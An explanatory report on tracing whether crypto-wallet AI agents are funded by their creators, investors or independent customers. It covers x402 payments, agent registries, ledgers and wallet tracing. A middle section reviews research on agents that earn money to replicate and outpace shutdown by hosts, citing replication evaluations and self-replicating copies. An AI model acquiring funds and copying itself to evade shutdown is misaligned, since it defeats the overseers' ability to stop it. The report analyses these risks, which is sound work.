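# Tracing Funding Sources to Tell Creator-Subsidized AI Agents from Self-Funding Ones

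## What it means for an AI agent to pay its own way

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks over many steps, by searching the web, running code or calling other software. Some developers give an agent a crypto wallet so that it can buy what it needs, including the computing it runs on. Whether such an agent supports itself depends on who supplied the money, which the wallet balance doesn't show.

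A hypothetical agent answers questions about company accounts for a fee. Its server and language model cost $300 a month, which it pays from its wallet on the first of each month. On 1 June, before it pays the bill, the wallet holds $900. The person who set up the agent may have sent that money in May, speculators may have provided it by buying a crypto token named after the agent, or customers may have paid it by asking 9,000 questions at ten cents each. An observer would see the same balance and the same $300 payment in each case. But if the person who set up the agent loses interest, an agent funded by that person can run for three more months. An agent funded by token sales also has three months, unless more people buy the token. An agent funded by customers can keep running as long as they ask about 3,000 questions a month.

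The *creator* is the person or organization that set the agent up, together with every wallet and account they control. A *creator top-up* is money or paid-for resources that the creator gives the agent to keep it running. *Investor money* comes from people buying the agent's token or a stake in the agent, rather than a service. *Independent income* is money from parties that neither the creator nor the agent controls or funds, excluding investor money and gifts. An agent can receive all three kinds of funding at once.

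### Wallets, ledgers and payments

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, with no single owner. On most blockchains, anyone can look up the amount and time of any transfer and the addresses that sent and received it. A wallet is an address on the ledger together with a secret key, and whoever has the key can move the funds. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that control depends on having the key and doesn't require an account in a verified human's name. Software can therefore control a wallet without proof of identity. It also means that the ledger shows which address paid which, but doesn't name who controls them.

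Agents mostly deal in stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold a fixed value, such as USDC at one US dollar. Companies issue these tokens, and Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the two fields, that the issuers Circle and Tether freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask them to. Financial regulation has applied mainly at exchanges, the businesses that swap ordinary money for crypto and back.

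x402 is a protocol by which software pays for a web request, usually in USDC. Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025), in *x402*, the paper with which the American exchange Coinbase introduced it, presented it as a way for agents to buy data and computing with no human in the loop; one of their examples is an agent renting graphics processors at $0.50 a minute. Coinbase's *How x402 works* sets out the sequence. A program requests something from a server, and the server replies that payment is required, with a price and a recipient. The program repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server has the payment checked, does the work, collects the money and returns the result. (The buyer signs, and a service called a facilitator usually submits the payment to the blockchain.) The invented agent above could charge its ten cents this way, and it could buy its own model calls the same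 way. A payment of this kind is a *settlement* once the blockchain has recorded it.

### Spending, deciding and earning

People discussing agents with wallets tend not to distinguish between an agent that can spend money, one that can decide on spending without a human, and one that earns what it spends.

It is easy to give an AI agent the ability to spend money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists off-the-shelf products for this, including Coinbase's AgentKit, which gives an agent tools to manage a wallet, and ElizaOS, a framework whose ready-made agents include one that launches meme tokens. Some products put a managed agent inside an existing wallet and require no engineering. An agent's ability to pay a bill is therefore evidence only that somebody set it up to spend money.

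Whether an agent can decide how to spend money depends on its permissions, and it can have those permissions without earning any of the money. Like an employee with a company card, an agent whose creator refills its wallet each month may choose every purchase. An agent can also earn money, or try to, while a human decides how it is spent. The blog post *I'm an Autonomous AI*, signed by Aurora, an agent that looks for paid work in code audits and bounties, describes an arrangement in which every payment goes to a wallet its creator controls and every expense needs the creator's consent. I think the post goes wrong on the remedy, because it treats an agent that holds its own keys as "economically independent". Keys let an agent spend what is in the wallet, but if only the creator ever puts money in, the agent depends on the creator as much as before.

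Allen and colleagues dispute the wider claim, common among firms selling wallets and payment protocols for agents, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive". They distinguish *intelligence autonomy*, which is acting on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, from *execution autonomy*, which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. People mean the second when they call a blockchain program autonomous. A wallet provides neither, since it doesn't make the model more intelligent and an administrator can still switch off the server. It does add *automation*, meaning payments that need no human approval, but conventional payment systems can provide that too. The argument holds for wallets but has less bearing on income, since a wallet doesn't bring in customers, and an agent that does have customers depends on its creator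 in at least one fewer way.

An AI agent pays its own way only if its income covers its costs, so income alone cannot show that it does. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. Judging whether that agent paid its way requires knowing how much the posts cost to produce.

### The self-sovereign agent

The same paper gives the fullest definition of an agent that does pay its way. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without continuing human participation. Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means it works without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it can obtain, manage and spend enough resources to keep going "without a fixed human sponsor". Persistence means it can move or copy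 itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its methods when conditions change.

The paper arranges these as a ladder. At Level 1 a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the means of payment, and ending the agent is trivial. Level 2 begins when the agent controls funds and expects to break even over some period, such as a week:

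E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are, in order, model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Level 3 adds replication, and Level 4 adds adaptation.

This definition can misclassify a real wallet because R is total revenue, whoever pays it. Suppose the creator of the invented agent secretly bought 3,000 questions a month at ten cents each. Revenue would be $300 and the inequality would hold, but the creator would still be paying the whole bill. The formula allows this, although Qu and colleagues plainly intend to exclude it, since they describe break-even as freeing the agent from direct human subsidy. The word "fixed" is also a problem, because an agent funded by a changing group of token buyers has no fixed sponsor but may have no independent income either. A stricter measure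 is the *coverage ratio*, which divides independent income by the full cost of keeping the agent running, whoever pays it.

### What happens when the sponsor stops paying

A creator who is an agent's only source of funds can stop it by no longer adding money. For example, the Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project called Conway, checks its wallet balance, economizes when funds run low, and stops its loop when the balance reaches zero, according to the crypto outlet Bankless. The agent can keep running until it has spent what is left in its wallet, which would take the invented agent, with its $900, three more months. A creator who also holds the wallet's key can shorten the delay by emptying the wallet.

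When a creator stops funding a subsidized agent, the agent may stop only until somebody else pays for it. Hu and Fangting (2026) describe this possibility in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about agents whose owners die. They observe that an agent running on blockchain infrastructure goes bankrupt rather than dying, and that anyone can revive it with a new top-up, even decades later. Their 2035 setting is fiction, but the point about top-ups follows from how wallets work, since anyone can send money to an address without permission.

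When an agent's independent income covers its full running cost, its creator can't stop it by refusing to pay, but others can still shut it down. Qu and colleagues call the hosting provider the choke point of Level 2, because a host can shut down the machine no matter how much money is in the wallet. The creator may also keep some control over the earnings. In one arrangement the paper describes, an agent and its copies share a wallet with the developer, who can hinder them all by withdrawing the funds. In another, each copy has a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer. The developer loses all control of the money only when each copy has sole control of its wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first.

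Income alone cannot stop a host from shutting an agent down, but an agent with a surplus can rent a second server and start a copy there. The paper's condition for persistence is that new copies start faster than hosts and authorities take old ones down.

### Where the concern comes from

Researchers were writing about self-funding as a safety problem before agents could do much of it. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a study from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" by four abilities. The first two were making money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime, and using it to get more computing power. They warned that copies beyond human control could spend money to make more copies. They tested four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model on twelve tasks. The agents completed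 only the easiest, and the researchers judged them far from capable of replicating. Those results are now out of date, but the choice of tasks is still instructive. One task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, but none was to earn money, and the researchers supplied the account credentials for most tasks, so the suite tested spending and the steps leading up to it with a sponsor's support.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for four capabilities an AI agent needs to replicate itself, one of which is obtaining money or computing power. Allen and colleagues report that the models of that time could rent cloud servers and write self-propagating programs but could not complete the whole replication process, and that they had particular trouble with identity checks. An agent that has money can still fail an identity check, which is one reason Qu and colleagues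 look at model and cloud services that accept crypto.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) added that, among replicating systems, selection will lead copies that make money more efficiently to displace those that do not. The nearest existing case is Spore.fun, launched in 2024. According to Hu and Fangting, its agents issue tokens to fund themselves and breed successors. Selection there presumably favors whatever attracts token buyers, which may have little to do with useful work.

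*Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, shifted attention from copying models to copying agents. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one agent from another, so copying an agent takes a second. The agent rents access to a model from a provider. A copy might run for a while on free hosting or a user's stored credit card, but it would probably have to raise money eventually. The post lists cutting off funds as one of several ways to shut such agents down, along with action by hosts or model providers and the exploitation of software flaws. It describes card payments as fairly easy to block and expresses uncertainty about crypto.

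It remains uncertain how close agents are to supporting themselves economically. Qu and colleagues read the benchmarks as showing that agents can earn more than they cost on a range of separate tasks, but they concede a substantial gap between that and operating continuously in open markets. They add that most existing agents with wallets rely on a single source of money, typically the sale of meme coins. This report classifies that as investor money, and a creator's withdrawal affects agents funded this way differently from those funded by a subsidy or by customers.

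The table compares the power to stop an agent by withholding money. Hosts, model providers, stablecoin issuers and anyone holding the wallet's key may be able to stop it in other ways, however it is funded.

| Source of funds | Who can stop the agent by withholding money | If the creator stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Creator top-ups | The creator, once the balance runs out | The agent stops when the money is gone, unless somebody else tops it up |
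| Investor money | No single person in most cases; buyers as a group, by losing interest | The agent runs on the reserve from past sales, and for longer if the token keeps selling |
| Independent income | Customers as a group, or one customer who provides most of the income | The agent continues while income covers its full running cost, and may spend a surplus on copies |

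## Drawing up an agent's accounts: wallets, bills and missing records

An agent's money often sits in several places, and many of its bills go to somebody else. Working out who funds it starts with a single ledger that covers every wallet and account the agent uses and every cost of running it, including costs not paid from any of them. Each row needs a date, a sender, a recipient, an amount, the token or currency, its dollar value at the time, and the record that supports it. Labels such as "top-up" or "sale" can wait until the sender has been traced. Even careful tracing can give a wrong answer if rows are missing.

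### Which wallets to include

A public registry is the easiest place to start. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, and its registry went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 registrations on 26 networks that August. Each registration is a token that its holder can sell, and it has two addresses, which Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* warns are easy to confuse. The *owner address* holds the token, and whoever controls that address can transfer the agent, edit its description and choose its wallet. The agent signs and acts with the *agent wallet*. The owner is usually the creator, so money in the owner address counts as the creator's, and a transfer from there to the agent wallet is a creator top-up.

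When someone registers an agent, the registry records that person's address as the agent wallet. The owner can replace it, but only with a signature from the new wallet. If the owner transfers the agent, the registry clears the field. An observer who looks up an agent wallet may therefore find a separate wallet, the owner's address, or nothing.

Jin and colleagues faced this problem when they studied what registered agents do on the blockchain. On three networks, they sampled 746 identities that offered services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They looked up each identity's agent wallet in the registry. Where the field was empty, they used the owner's address but did not treat it as evidence of a separate agent wallet. Removing duplicates left 605 wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one successful transaction between 1 January and 1 August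 2026.

Falling back on the owner's address is reasonable in a survey of activity but riskier in the accounts of one agent, because the owner may keep savings and money for other projects at the same address. A filled wallet field calls for the same caution, since the default is the address that registered the agent. The first check is whether the wallet address matches the owner's. If it does, blockchain records alone can't distinguish the agent's money from the owner's, and the accounts also need invoices, sales logs or the owner's books. Even a separate wallet doesn't establish who is acting. Jin and colleagues caution that a transaction from a linked wallet doesn't prove that the agent made it.

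The agent wallet can also change. Each change leaves an entry on the blockchain, so an observer can list every wallet the agent has had and when it was in use. This history matters most after a sale, because the wallet field is empty until the buyer authorizes a wallet. Until then, the fallback leads to the buyer's address, while the agent's earlier income is in a wallet the registry no longer lists.

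Several agents may share a wallet. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, credited a payment to an agent only if no other agent declared the same wallet at the time, and excluded all other payments. This gave them a safe minimum for each agent's income. For a single case, it is usually better to draw up one account that combines the income and costs of all the agents sharing the wallet.

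Some income goes to addresses that aren't in the registry. On the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace where agents hire other agents, the customer pays into a shared escrow contract, a blockchain program that holds the money until the work is done and then pays an address recorded for that job. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between those payout addresses and the wallets that agents had declared, so accounts based on the registry alone would have missed every such payment.

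The agent's registration file may also list wallets. Under an earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, it could list them on any network, even one where the agent isn't registered. An agent that sells through x402 also reveals an address whenever somebody requests its service, because the demand for payment names the recipient, and one can read that address without paying. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the recipients named in x402's main catalog to match 25,163 advertised services on the Base network to only 811 addresses, so address sharing is common here too.

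### What to pull from the blockchain

On Ethereum and networks built like it, the record of what enters and leaves a wallet is split across several lists. The guide to tax and accounting records from Etherscan, a site for searching these networks, combines three of them. The first holds ordinary transactions, which an account signed and submitted. The second holds *internal transactions*, in which a contract moves the network's own coin, such as ether, while it runs. The third holds transfers of tokens such as USDC.

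If a contract sends ether to the agent, the first list may not show it, because the transaction that triggered the payment went from somebody else to the contract. SQD's *Internal transactions explained* gives an example of how many calls can be missed this way. Over 20 Ethereum blocks, users sent 66 transactions directly to the USDC contract, but it received 260 calls when those from other contracts were included. These figures don't measure missing income, since many such calls move no money and USDC transfers have their own list, but they do show how little one can learn from a transaction's stated recipient.

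Internal transactions are also harder to get. A node (a computer that keeps a copy of the blockchain) has to rerun the old transaction to recover them, and many public nodes don't offer this, so most people rely on an explorer or a data service. The wallet app MetaMask omits internal transactions from its activity list even though they change the balance, so a creator who shares a screenshot of that list may unknowingly leave out incoming payments.

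One transaction can appear in all three lists. Identifying each token transfer by its transaction's identifier and its position within that transaction prevents double counting. Amounts are given in the token's smallest unit, so 10,000 units of USDC are one cent. Failed transactions also belong in the ledger, because the sender still pays the network fee. Jin and colleagues excluded them, which made sense for counting activity.

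A balance check shows whether the lists are complete. Etherscan's guide explains how to convert a date into a block number and look up what an address held at that block. For each token, the opening balance plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out, should equal the closing balance. For the network's own coin, the fees the wallet paid must also be subtracted. A difference means something is missing. Each wallet on each network needs a separate check, and the check can't detect a wallet that nobody listed or a bill that somebody else paid.

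### Who paid, in a single x402 payment

An x402 payment is easy to misread because the address that submits it usually belongs to neither the buyer nor the seller. The payment uses a transfer method that Kim, Britz and Knott (2020) proposed in *ERC-3009* to let someone else pay a token holder's network fee. The holder signs a message that authorizes one transfer and specifies the payer, recipient, amount, time limit and a random number that prevents reuse. Anyone who has the message can submit it. The token contract checks that the payer signed it and then moves the money.

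A sample message in *Exact Scheme*, part of the x402 specification, authorizes a payment of 10,000 units, or one cent in USDC, from an address beginning 0x857b to one beginning 0x2096. The message is valid for 65 seconds. If the payer is a customer and the recipient is the agent, the agent's server receives the signed message, then a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the fee. The blockchain then holds one transaction and two *events*, which are log entries that the USDC contract writes.

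| Record | Field | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Sender | The facilitator's address | Submits the payment and pays the fee |
| Transaction | Recipient | The USDC contract | Moves the money |
| AuthorizationUsed event | Authorizer | 0x857b… | Payer |
| Transfer event | From | 0x857b… | Payer |
| Transfer event | To | 0x2096… | Recipient |
| Transfer event | Value | 10,000 units, or $0.01 | Amount |

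The "authorizer" field of the AuthorizationUsed event identifies the true payer. Ling and colleagues took the payer from this field and checked it against the "from" field of the Transfer event, which should match. The facilitator never owns the money. x402's *Facilitator* says that the service is optional and that a server may submit payments itself. In that case the sender of the transaction is the seller, who isn't the payer either.

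Reading the wrong field causes two errors. On the income side, a thousand customers who use the same facilitator look like one large customer. On the spending side, the agent's own purchases are missing from its list of ordinary transactions and appear only among the token transfers, because a facilitator submits them too. The count of 445 active wallets misses these purchases as well, since it covers only transactions that the wallets sent, so an agent that did nothing except buy through x402 would have looked inactive.

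Some authorized transfers aren't x402 payments. Ling and colleagues found about 140 million authorized transfers on Base in 280 days, worth $772 million. Known facilitators submitted 137 million of them, but these were worth only $44 million, an average of 32 cents each. The others averaged roughly $204. An investigator shouldn't record a large authorized transfer from an unknown submitter as a sale without further evidence. Some x402 payments also produce no AuthorizationUsed event, since Coinbase's facilitator also supports Permit2, another way of approving token transfers. The Transfer event still identifies the payer and recipient.

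Escrow payments are harder to trace to the client because the agent receives the money from the escrow contract. The release record contains a job number, and the record made when the job began gives the client's address for that number. The escrow deducts platform and evaluation fees before it pays out, so the ledger should show the full price as a receipt and the fees as a cost.

Some newer payment systems don't record each payment on the blockchain. x402's *Payment Schemes* includes a scheme that adds up many small payments before settling them, and Circle, the company behind USDC, runs a service that collects signed payments and settles only the net amounts. Netting can badly distort an agent's accounts. If an agent earns $40 and spends $60, with $30 of the spending going through the same service as its sales, the blockchain shows a receipt of $10 and other spending of $30. The agent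 appears to cover a third of its costs when it actually covers two thirds. The data service Dune notes a similar gap in its records of the Machine Payments Protocol, an alternative to x402, because a customer's usage during a payment session is metered off the blockchain.

### Bills and income that never reach the wallet

The larger gaps are on the cost side. ATXP's *How Agents Pay for API Calls* describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent uses the developer's key for a paid service and the provider charges the developer's account. The agent's wallet therefore has no record of the bill. ATXP sells an alternative, so it has an interest in calling this the wrong model, but its description fits how most software is built.

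These bills count toward the full running cost. The five costs in Qu and colleagues' break-even formula, from model calls to failed attempts, are a good starting list. Invoices for models and tools normally include failed attempts already, so adding those separately would count them twice. Marketplace commissions and card-processing fees also belong on the list. If a provider gives free credits, the ledger should record what the agent used at the normal price, with the provider as the payer, because the agent will have to pay that price when the credits run out.

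The creator's own work is harder to value. To keep running, an agent may need somebody to spend five hours a month restarting it and repairing its code, but nobody sends an invoice for those hours. Any hourly rate is a guess, so it's best to list the cost of this work on a separate line that readers can leave out. The initial cost of building the agent isn't a running cost.

Most of the missing items have a record somewhere, but an outsider can seldom get it without the creator's help.

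| Missing from the wallet | Record that fills the gap | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls and credits | The provider's usage report and invoice | Holder of the provider account, usually the creator |
| Servers charged to a card | Cloud invoice | Holder of the cloud account, usually the creator |
| Tools and data bought off the blockchain | Seller's receipt | Buyer or seller |
| Network fees paid by a facilitator | Fee on the facilitator's transaction | Anyone |
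| Money in a prepaid platform balance | Platform account statement | Account holder or platform |
| Money held at an exchange | Exchange account history | Account holder or exchange |
| Income from cards | Payment-processor statement | Holder of the merchant account, usually the creator |
| Payments settled in batches | Payment-by-payment log | Buyer, seller or batching service |

Sponsored network fees are the exception, because anyone can look them up. They are also small. Coinbase lists fee sponsorship as a benefit of using a facilitator, since neither side needs to hold the network's coin. Ling and colleagues put the fees for all 137 million payments on Base at about $355,583, roughly a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, fees for an agent that answers 3,000 questions a month come to about $8.

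For x402 purchases, the seller's reply includes a settlement record that the agent can save as a receipt. The random number in the signed message also appears in the AuthorizationUsed event, so anyone with the buyer's or seller's log can match it to the exact payment on the blockchain. This is useful when a creator supplies a spreadsheet of sales and somebody else has to check it.

A prepaid balance needs its own account in the ledger. If the creator loads $100 onto a platform for the agent, that is a $100 creator top-up, and the cost arises later, as the agent spends the balance. If the agent loads the $100 from its own wallet, the deposit is only a transfer, and recording both the deposit and the later purchases as costs would count the same spending twice.

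Missing card income produces the opposite error, making revenue from real customers look like a subsidy. Suppose 30 people each pay $20 a month by card for an agent's reports. Jin and colleagues give the standard American rate of the processor Stripe as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fees are $26.40 and the creator's bank account receives $573.60. The creator buys USDC with that money and sends it to the agent. On the blockchain, this transfer looks identical to a top-up from the creator. The processor's statement shows $600 in sales and $26.40 in fees, so the transfer only passes on the proceeds. If the creator had sent $700, the extra $126.40 would be a top-up.

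### A growing balance with a subsidy behind it

The question-answering agent from the previous section paid its own bills. Suppose instead that its creator pays for the server and the model by card, and the agent uses its wallet only to buy some company data. In one month, customers ask 600 questions at ten cents each.

| Item | Change in wallet | Running cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments | +$60 | | |
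| Company data | −$12 | $12 | Agent |
| Model calls | $0 | $220 | Creator |
| Server | $0 | $80 | Creator |
| Network fees | $0 | $2 | Facilitator |
| **Total** | **+$48** | **$314** | |

The creator has paid $300 of the $314 it cost to run the agent, or about 96%. The wallet's balance grows by $48 over the same period, so the agent would look profitable to anyone who checked only the wallet. Customers' payments would cover 19% of the cost even if every customer were independent.

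The creator spent $300 on resources for the agent, and the ledger should record that amount twice, as a top-up and as a cost. The two entries cancel, so the wallet balance stays correct and the subsidy becomes visible. If the creator won't share the invoices, those lines should read "unknown", because a spreadsheet can treat a blank as zero and make the agent look more self-supporting than it is. Missing card income makes the agent look less self-supporting, so the accounts should list which records are missing, not just how many.

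### Removing transfers, swaps and price changes

Transfers between the agent's own wallets, or between a wallet and the agent's account at an exchange or platform, aren't receipts, because the agent already had the money. The outgoing and incoming entries should match in token and amount, and the ledger can drop both, keeping any fee as a cost. If the agent moves money between networks, the two entries are in different records and the amount that arrives may be slightly smaller. Transfers from the owner address need to stay in the ledger. The creator may regard all of these wallets as "mine", but dropping those transfers would delete the top-ups that the accounts are meant to find.

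Refunds need similar care. A refund from a seller reduces a cost, and one that the agent gives a customer reduces its income.

A *swap* exchanges one token for another, and the incoming half looks like a payment from a stranger in a list of token transfers. To identify swaps, Jin and colleagues first matched the code at the start of each transaction, which indicates the function it calls. They then looked up the unidentified transactions in a database of trades, counting a multi-step trade once. Swaps made up 13,079 of the 87,359 transactions in their sample, or 15%. They could not classify 52% of the transactions, mostly because custom contracts hid what the transaction did. For a single agent, a more direct test is to add up everything that entered and left its wallets in the same transaction. If one token went out and another of about the same value came in, the agent exchanged something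 it already owned. Only the trading fee and any loss on the exchange count as costs.

Some agents earn money by trading, so their swaps can't be left out of the ledger. The gain, meaning the sale price minus what the tokens cost, belongs on its own line. An agent that buys a token for $500 and sells it for $520 has made $20 before fees. Recording full sale prices as income would make a frequent trader look wealthy even if it lost money on every trade. Similarly, a deposit returned by a lending service isn't income, though interest on it may be.

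Price changes alter a wallet's dollar value without any transfer. A wallet with 0.2 ether is worth $400 when ether costs $2,000, and $500 when it costs $2,500. To keep such gains separate from income, the ledger should balance in units of each token before each transfer is converted into dollars at the price when it happened. Xiong and colleagues converted network fees this way, using the hourly exchange price nearest to the transaction, within two hours. Any change in the wallet's dollar value that the transfers don't explain is a gain or loss from prices, and should have its own line.

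Suppose an agent's main wallet receives $1,060 of USDC in a month, and the dollar value of its remaining ether rises by $100. Of the USDC, $600 came from the agent's second wallet, $400 from selling ether it already held, and $60 from x402 payments. Any gain or loss on the ether sale is recorded separately. Only the $60 is new money, so only those payments need to be traced to their source.

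## Following money back through wallets to its source

To trace an incoming payment, an investigator finds the address that sent it, identifies the earlier transfers that gave that address the money, and repeats this for the senders of those transfers. *AMLBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real money-laundering incidents, treats tracing as a series of decisions about which address to look up next, whether to go upstream or downstream, and when to stop. To find out who funds an agent, the investigator goes upstream, from the agent's wallet back to whoever supplied the money.

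### The search, step by step

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, give a complete algorithm that runs in either direction. They built it to follow stolen money into and out of mixers, services that pool deposits so that observers can't match them to withdrawals. It needs little change for an agent's receipts. For each trail, it keeps the current address, the token, the amount still to explain, the time, the number of hops so far and the identifier of the original transfer. Working backward, it goes like this:

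1. Start at the payer's address, with the token, amount and time of the payment.
2. Look up the address in a database of labels. If it belongs to an exchange or another service where trails end, write down the name and stop. (For an agent's accounts, stop at the creator's addresses too.)
3. List the transfers of the same token that reached the address before the payment left it.
4. Use a fixed rule to decide how much of the payment each transfer supplied, and drop those that supplied nothing.
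5. If the token came from a swap, switch to the token that the address gave up.
6. Move to the sender of each remaining transfer and repeat from step 2, with the earlier time and the smaller amount.

The time condition in step 3 prevents a payment from being traced to money that arrived after it. *Proof of Source of Funds* (Kavousi, Seres and Wang, 2026), a design for proving where crypto came from, adds two more conditions. A trail can't take more out of an address than it brought in, and no transfer can count twice.

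Suppose an agent receives 30 USDC from address A on 10 June. A was empty until it received 20 USDC from B on 8 June and 40 from C on 9 June. An exchange sent A another 500 USDC on 12 June, too late to have funded the payment. Fu and colleagues use a first-in-first-out rule in step 4, so the payment consists of B's 20 USDC and 10 of C's. B is labeled as an exchange's address, so that trail ends there. C got its 40 USDC by swapping 0.02 ether, which came from the creator's owner address. The trace therefore attributes $20 of the payment to an exchange and $10 to the creator.

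The $10 figure depends on the rule used to match payments to receipts. If the newest money leaves first, C supplied all $30. If B and C share the payment in proportion to what they sent, C supplied $20. All three calculations need A's full transaction history, because A might have already spent some of its receipts on earlier payments.

Recording the amount on each trail matters because anyone can send money to any address. Kavousi and colleagues describe attackers who send small sums of dirty money to honest users' addresses in order to contaminate them. A creator who once sent a dollar to a real customer would likewise have a path to every later payment by that customer, but the path could explain only a dollar. (The sender of a wallet's first money may say something about who set the wallet up even if the sum was tiny, but that is a different inference.)

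### Where a trail ends

Without a stopping rule, the search would continue back to the token's creation, which does not show who funds an agent. *Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (2020) notes that a backward trace can reach the transaction that first issued the coins, and tracing any USDC similarly leads back to Circle, its issuer.

Long trails also branch. If every address had ten earlier senders, five hops would produce 100,000 trails, and some would probably pass through people the creator has dealt with for unrelated reasons. An investigator who keeps searching until the creator turns up may therefore find a meaningless connection. *CryptoFlowBench* (2026), another test of tracing, gives the tracer a fixed budget and asks for the relevant transfers with as few irrelevant ones as possible. An investigator tracing an agent's accounts should likewise choose a depth before starting, use it for every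 receipt and report it. It also helps to follow amounts instead of every connection. Fu and colleagues traced 7,916 transactions upstream of 5,349 mixer deposits, or about one and a half per deposit.

| The trail reaches | What to record | Whether to continue |
|---|---|---|
| An address of the creator | Creator, with the amount | No |
| A person or business with a reliable label | The name | Only to find out who funds them |
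| An exchange | The exchange, customer unknown | Only with the exchange's records |
| A mixer | The mixer, depositor unknown | No, though other evidence may suggest candidates |
| A token swap | Both tokens and both amounts | Yes, with the token given up |
| A bridge between networks | The bridge and the other network | Yes, if the matching deposit is identifiable |
| A wallet platform's treasury | The platform, user unknown | Only with the platform's records |
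| The preset depth | Unresolved | No |

Ling and colleagues point out that a platform that manages wallets for its users' agents may top them all up from one treasury. On the blockchain, this looks the same as one operator funding many fake customers.

When Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that shared a funder, they stopped tracing at exchanges, swap routers and relayers. Otherwise, two strangers who had each withdrawn money from Binance would have ended up in the same group. The opposite error is to treat a trail that ends at one of these services as proof that the payer is independent, when it only means that the blockchain contains no more information about that payment.

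Mixers are built to break trails, and attempts to trace money through them have had limited success. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) looks for withdrawals by addresses with earlier links to the depositor, and for people whose withdrawals match someone's deposits in the set of pools used and the number of times. These methods identify only possible matches. Fu and colleagues tested three published methods of linking deposits to withdrawals on 27 laundering cases, and the most widely applicable one covered only four. The source of money an agent receives from a mixer should stay unresolved unless the payer comes forward.

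Tracing funds depends on labels that identify who owns each address, and these can be wrong or missing. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts mostly infer ownership from patterns of use, which produces both false matches and missed ones. The study avoided this problem because Austria requires crypto businesses to report their addresses to the authorities, but an ordinary investigator has no such register. An address's transactions can sometimes show what it is when it has no label. In *From Tweet to Theft* (2024), researchers followed a scam's proceeds to an unlabeled address that had received 88.2 ether. Most of the ether it received went on to addresses labeled as Binance's, and a contract created by Binance sent it small amounts of ether to cover fees. The researchers concluded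 that it was a Binance customer's deposit address.

Anyone who reports finding no link should also state the limits of the search, because an agent's creator could have paid from a network that nobody searched. *CryptoFlowBench* restricts such findings to the network, dates and types of transfer that its data cover.

### What an exchange withdrawal reveals

*From Tweet to Theft* describes an exchange as the effective owner of the crypto its customers deposit and the customers as its creditors, much as with a bank deposit. Saggese and colleagues explain that the exchange moves deposits into a small number of pooled wallets and keeps each customer's balance in a private ledger. When a customer withdraws, the exchange sends coins from a pooled wallet and reduces the balance in its ledger, so the blockchain shows only a payment from the exchange.

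One address may therefore send payments for thousands of people, and one person's withdrawals may come from several addresses. OneSafe's *Why does my crypto sending address keep changing?* says the payment service sends customers' transfers from a rotating pool of wallets so that nobody can trace a transfer back to a customer's account. So counting sending addresses is a poor way to count an agent's customers.

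Tracing past the pooled wallet doesn't help, because the coins that most recently entered it came from other customers or the exchange's own reserves and have no particular connection with the person who asked for the withdrawal. Of the $50.4 billion in transfers that Saggese and colleagues studied at 12 Austrian providers, 41.1% was money moving between a provider's own wallets. There may also be no earlier blockchain transfer to find. A creator who buys $200 of USDC with a bank transfer and withdraws it to the agent leaves the same blockchain record as a stranger who does the same, because the bank transfer appears only in private records.

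When funding trails end at exchanges, other evidence may still connect the payers. Ling and colleagues found three wallets that made 27 million x402 payments to themselves. Their first funds came from Binance and Gate, so the funding records couldn't show who owned the wallets. But all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025, which suggests common control.

The exchange's own records can extend the trail, because they link the withdrawal to an account, and the account to its earlier deposits and any bank account that paid in. They usually include a name as well. *Making Bitcoin Legal* (Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, 2018) describes the typical identity check as government photo ID and two utility bills, and notes that American regulators had required exchanges to register and make such checks since 2013. An outsider normally needs a court order or the account holder's cooperation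 to see these records. A creator can easily show that a withdrawal was theirs by sharing a statement, but it is harder to show that one wasn't, since a statement from one exchange doesn't cover accounts elsewhere.

Identifying an account holder may not be enough to establish whose money was in the account. In the High Court of Justice case *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), a scam victim sued the exchange Bitkub, where some of his USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin, had allegedly ended up. Bitkub could identify the account holder, but the judge accepted that this person either took part in illegal activity or fronted for people who did, which left open who was behind the account.

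Kavousi and colleagues propose a way for payers to prove the source of their money without disclosing their transaction history. The payer's computer produces a cryptographic proof that the money traces back to an approved source, such as a regulated exchange. Their prototype takes about 1.8 seconds to add each transaction. This would suit a customer who values privacy, but it wouldn't establish that the customer is independent of the agent's creator, because the creator could withdraw money from the same exchange and produce an equally valid proof.

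### Rules for mixed money

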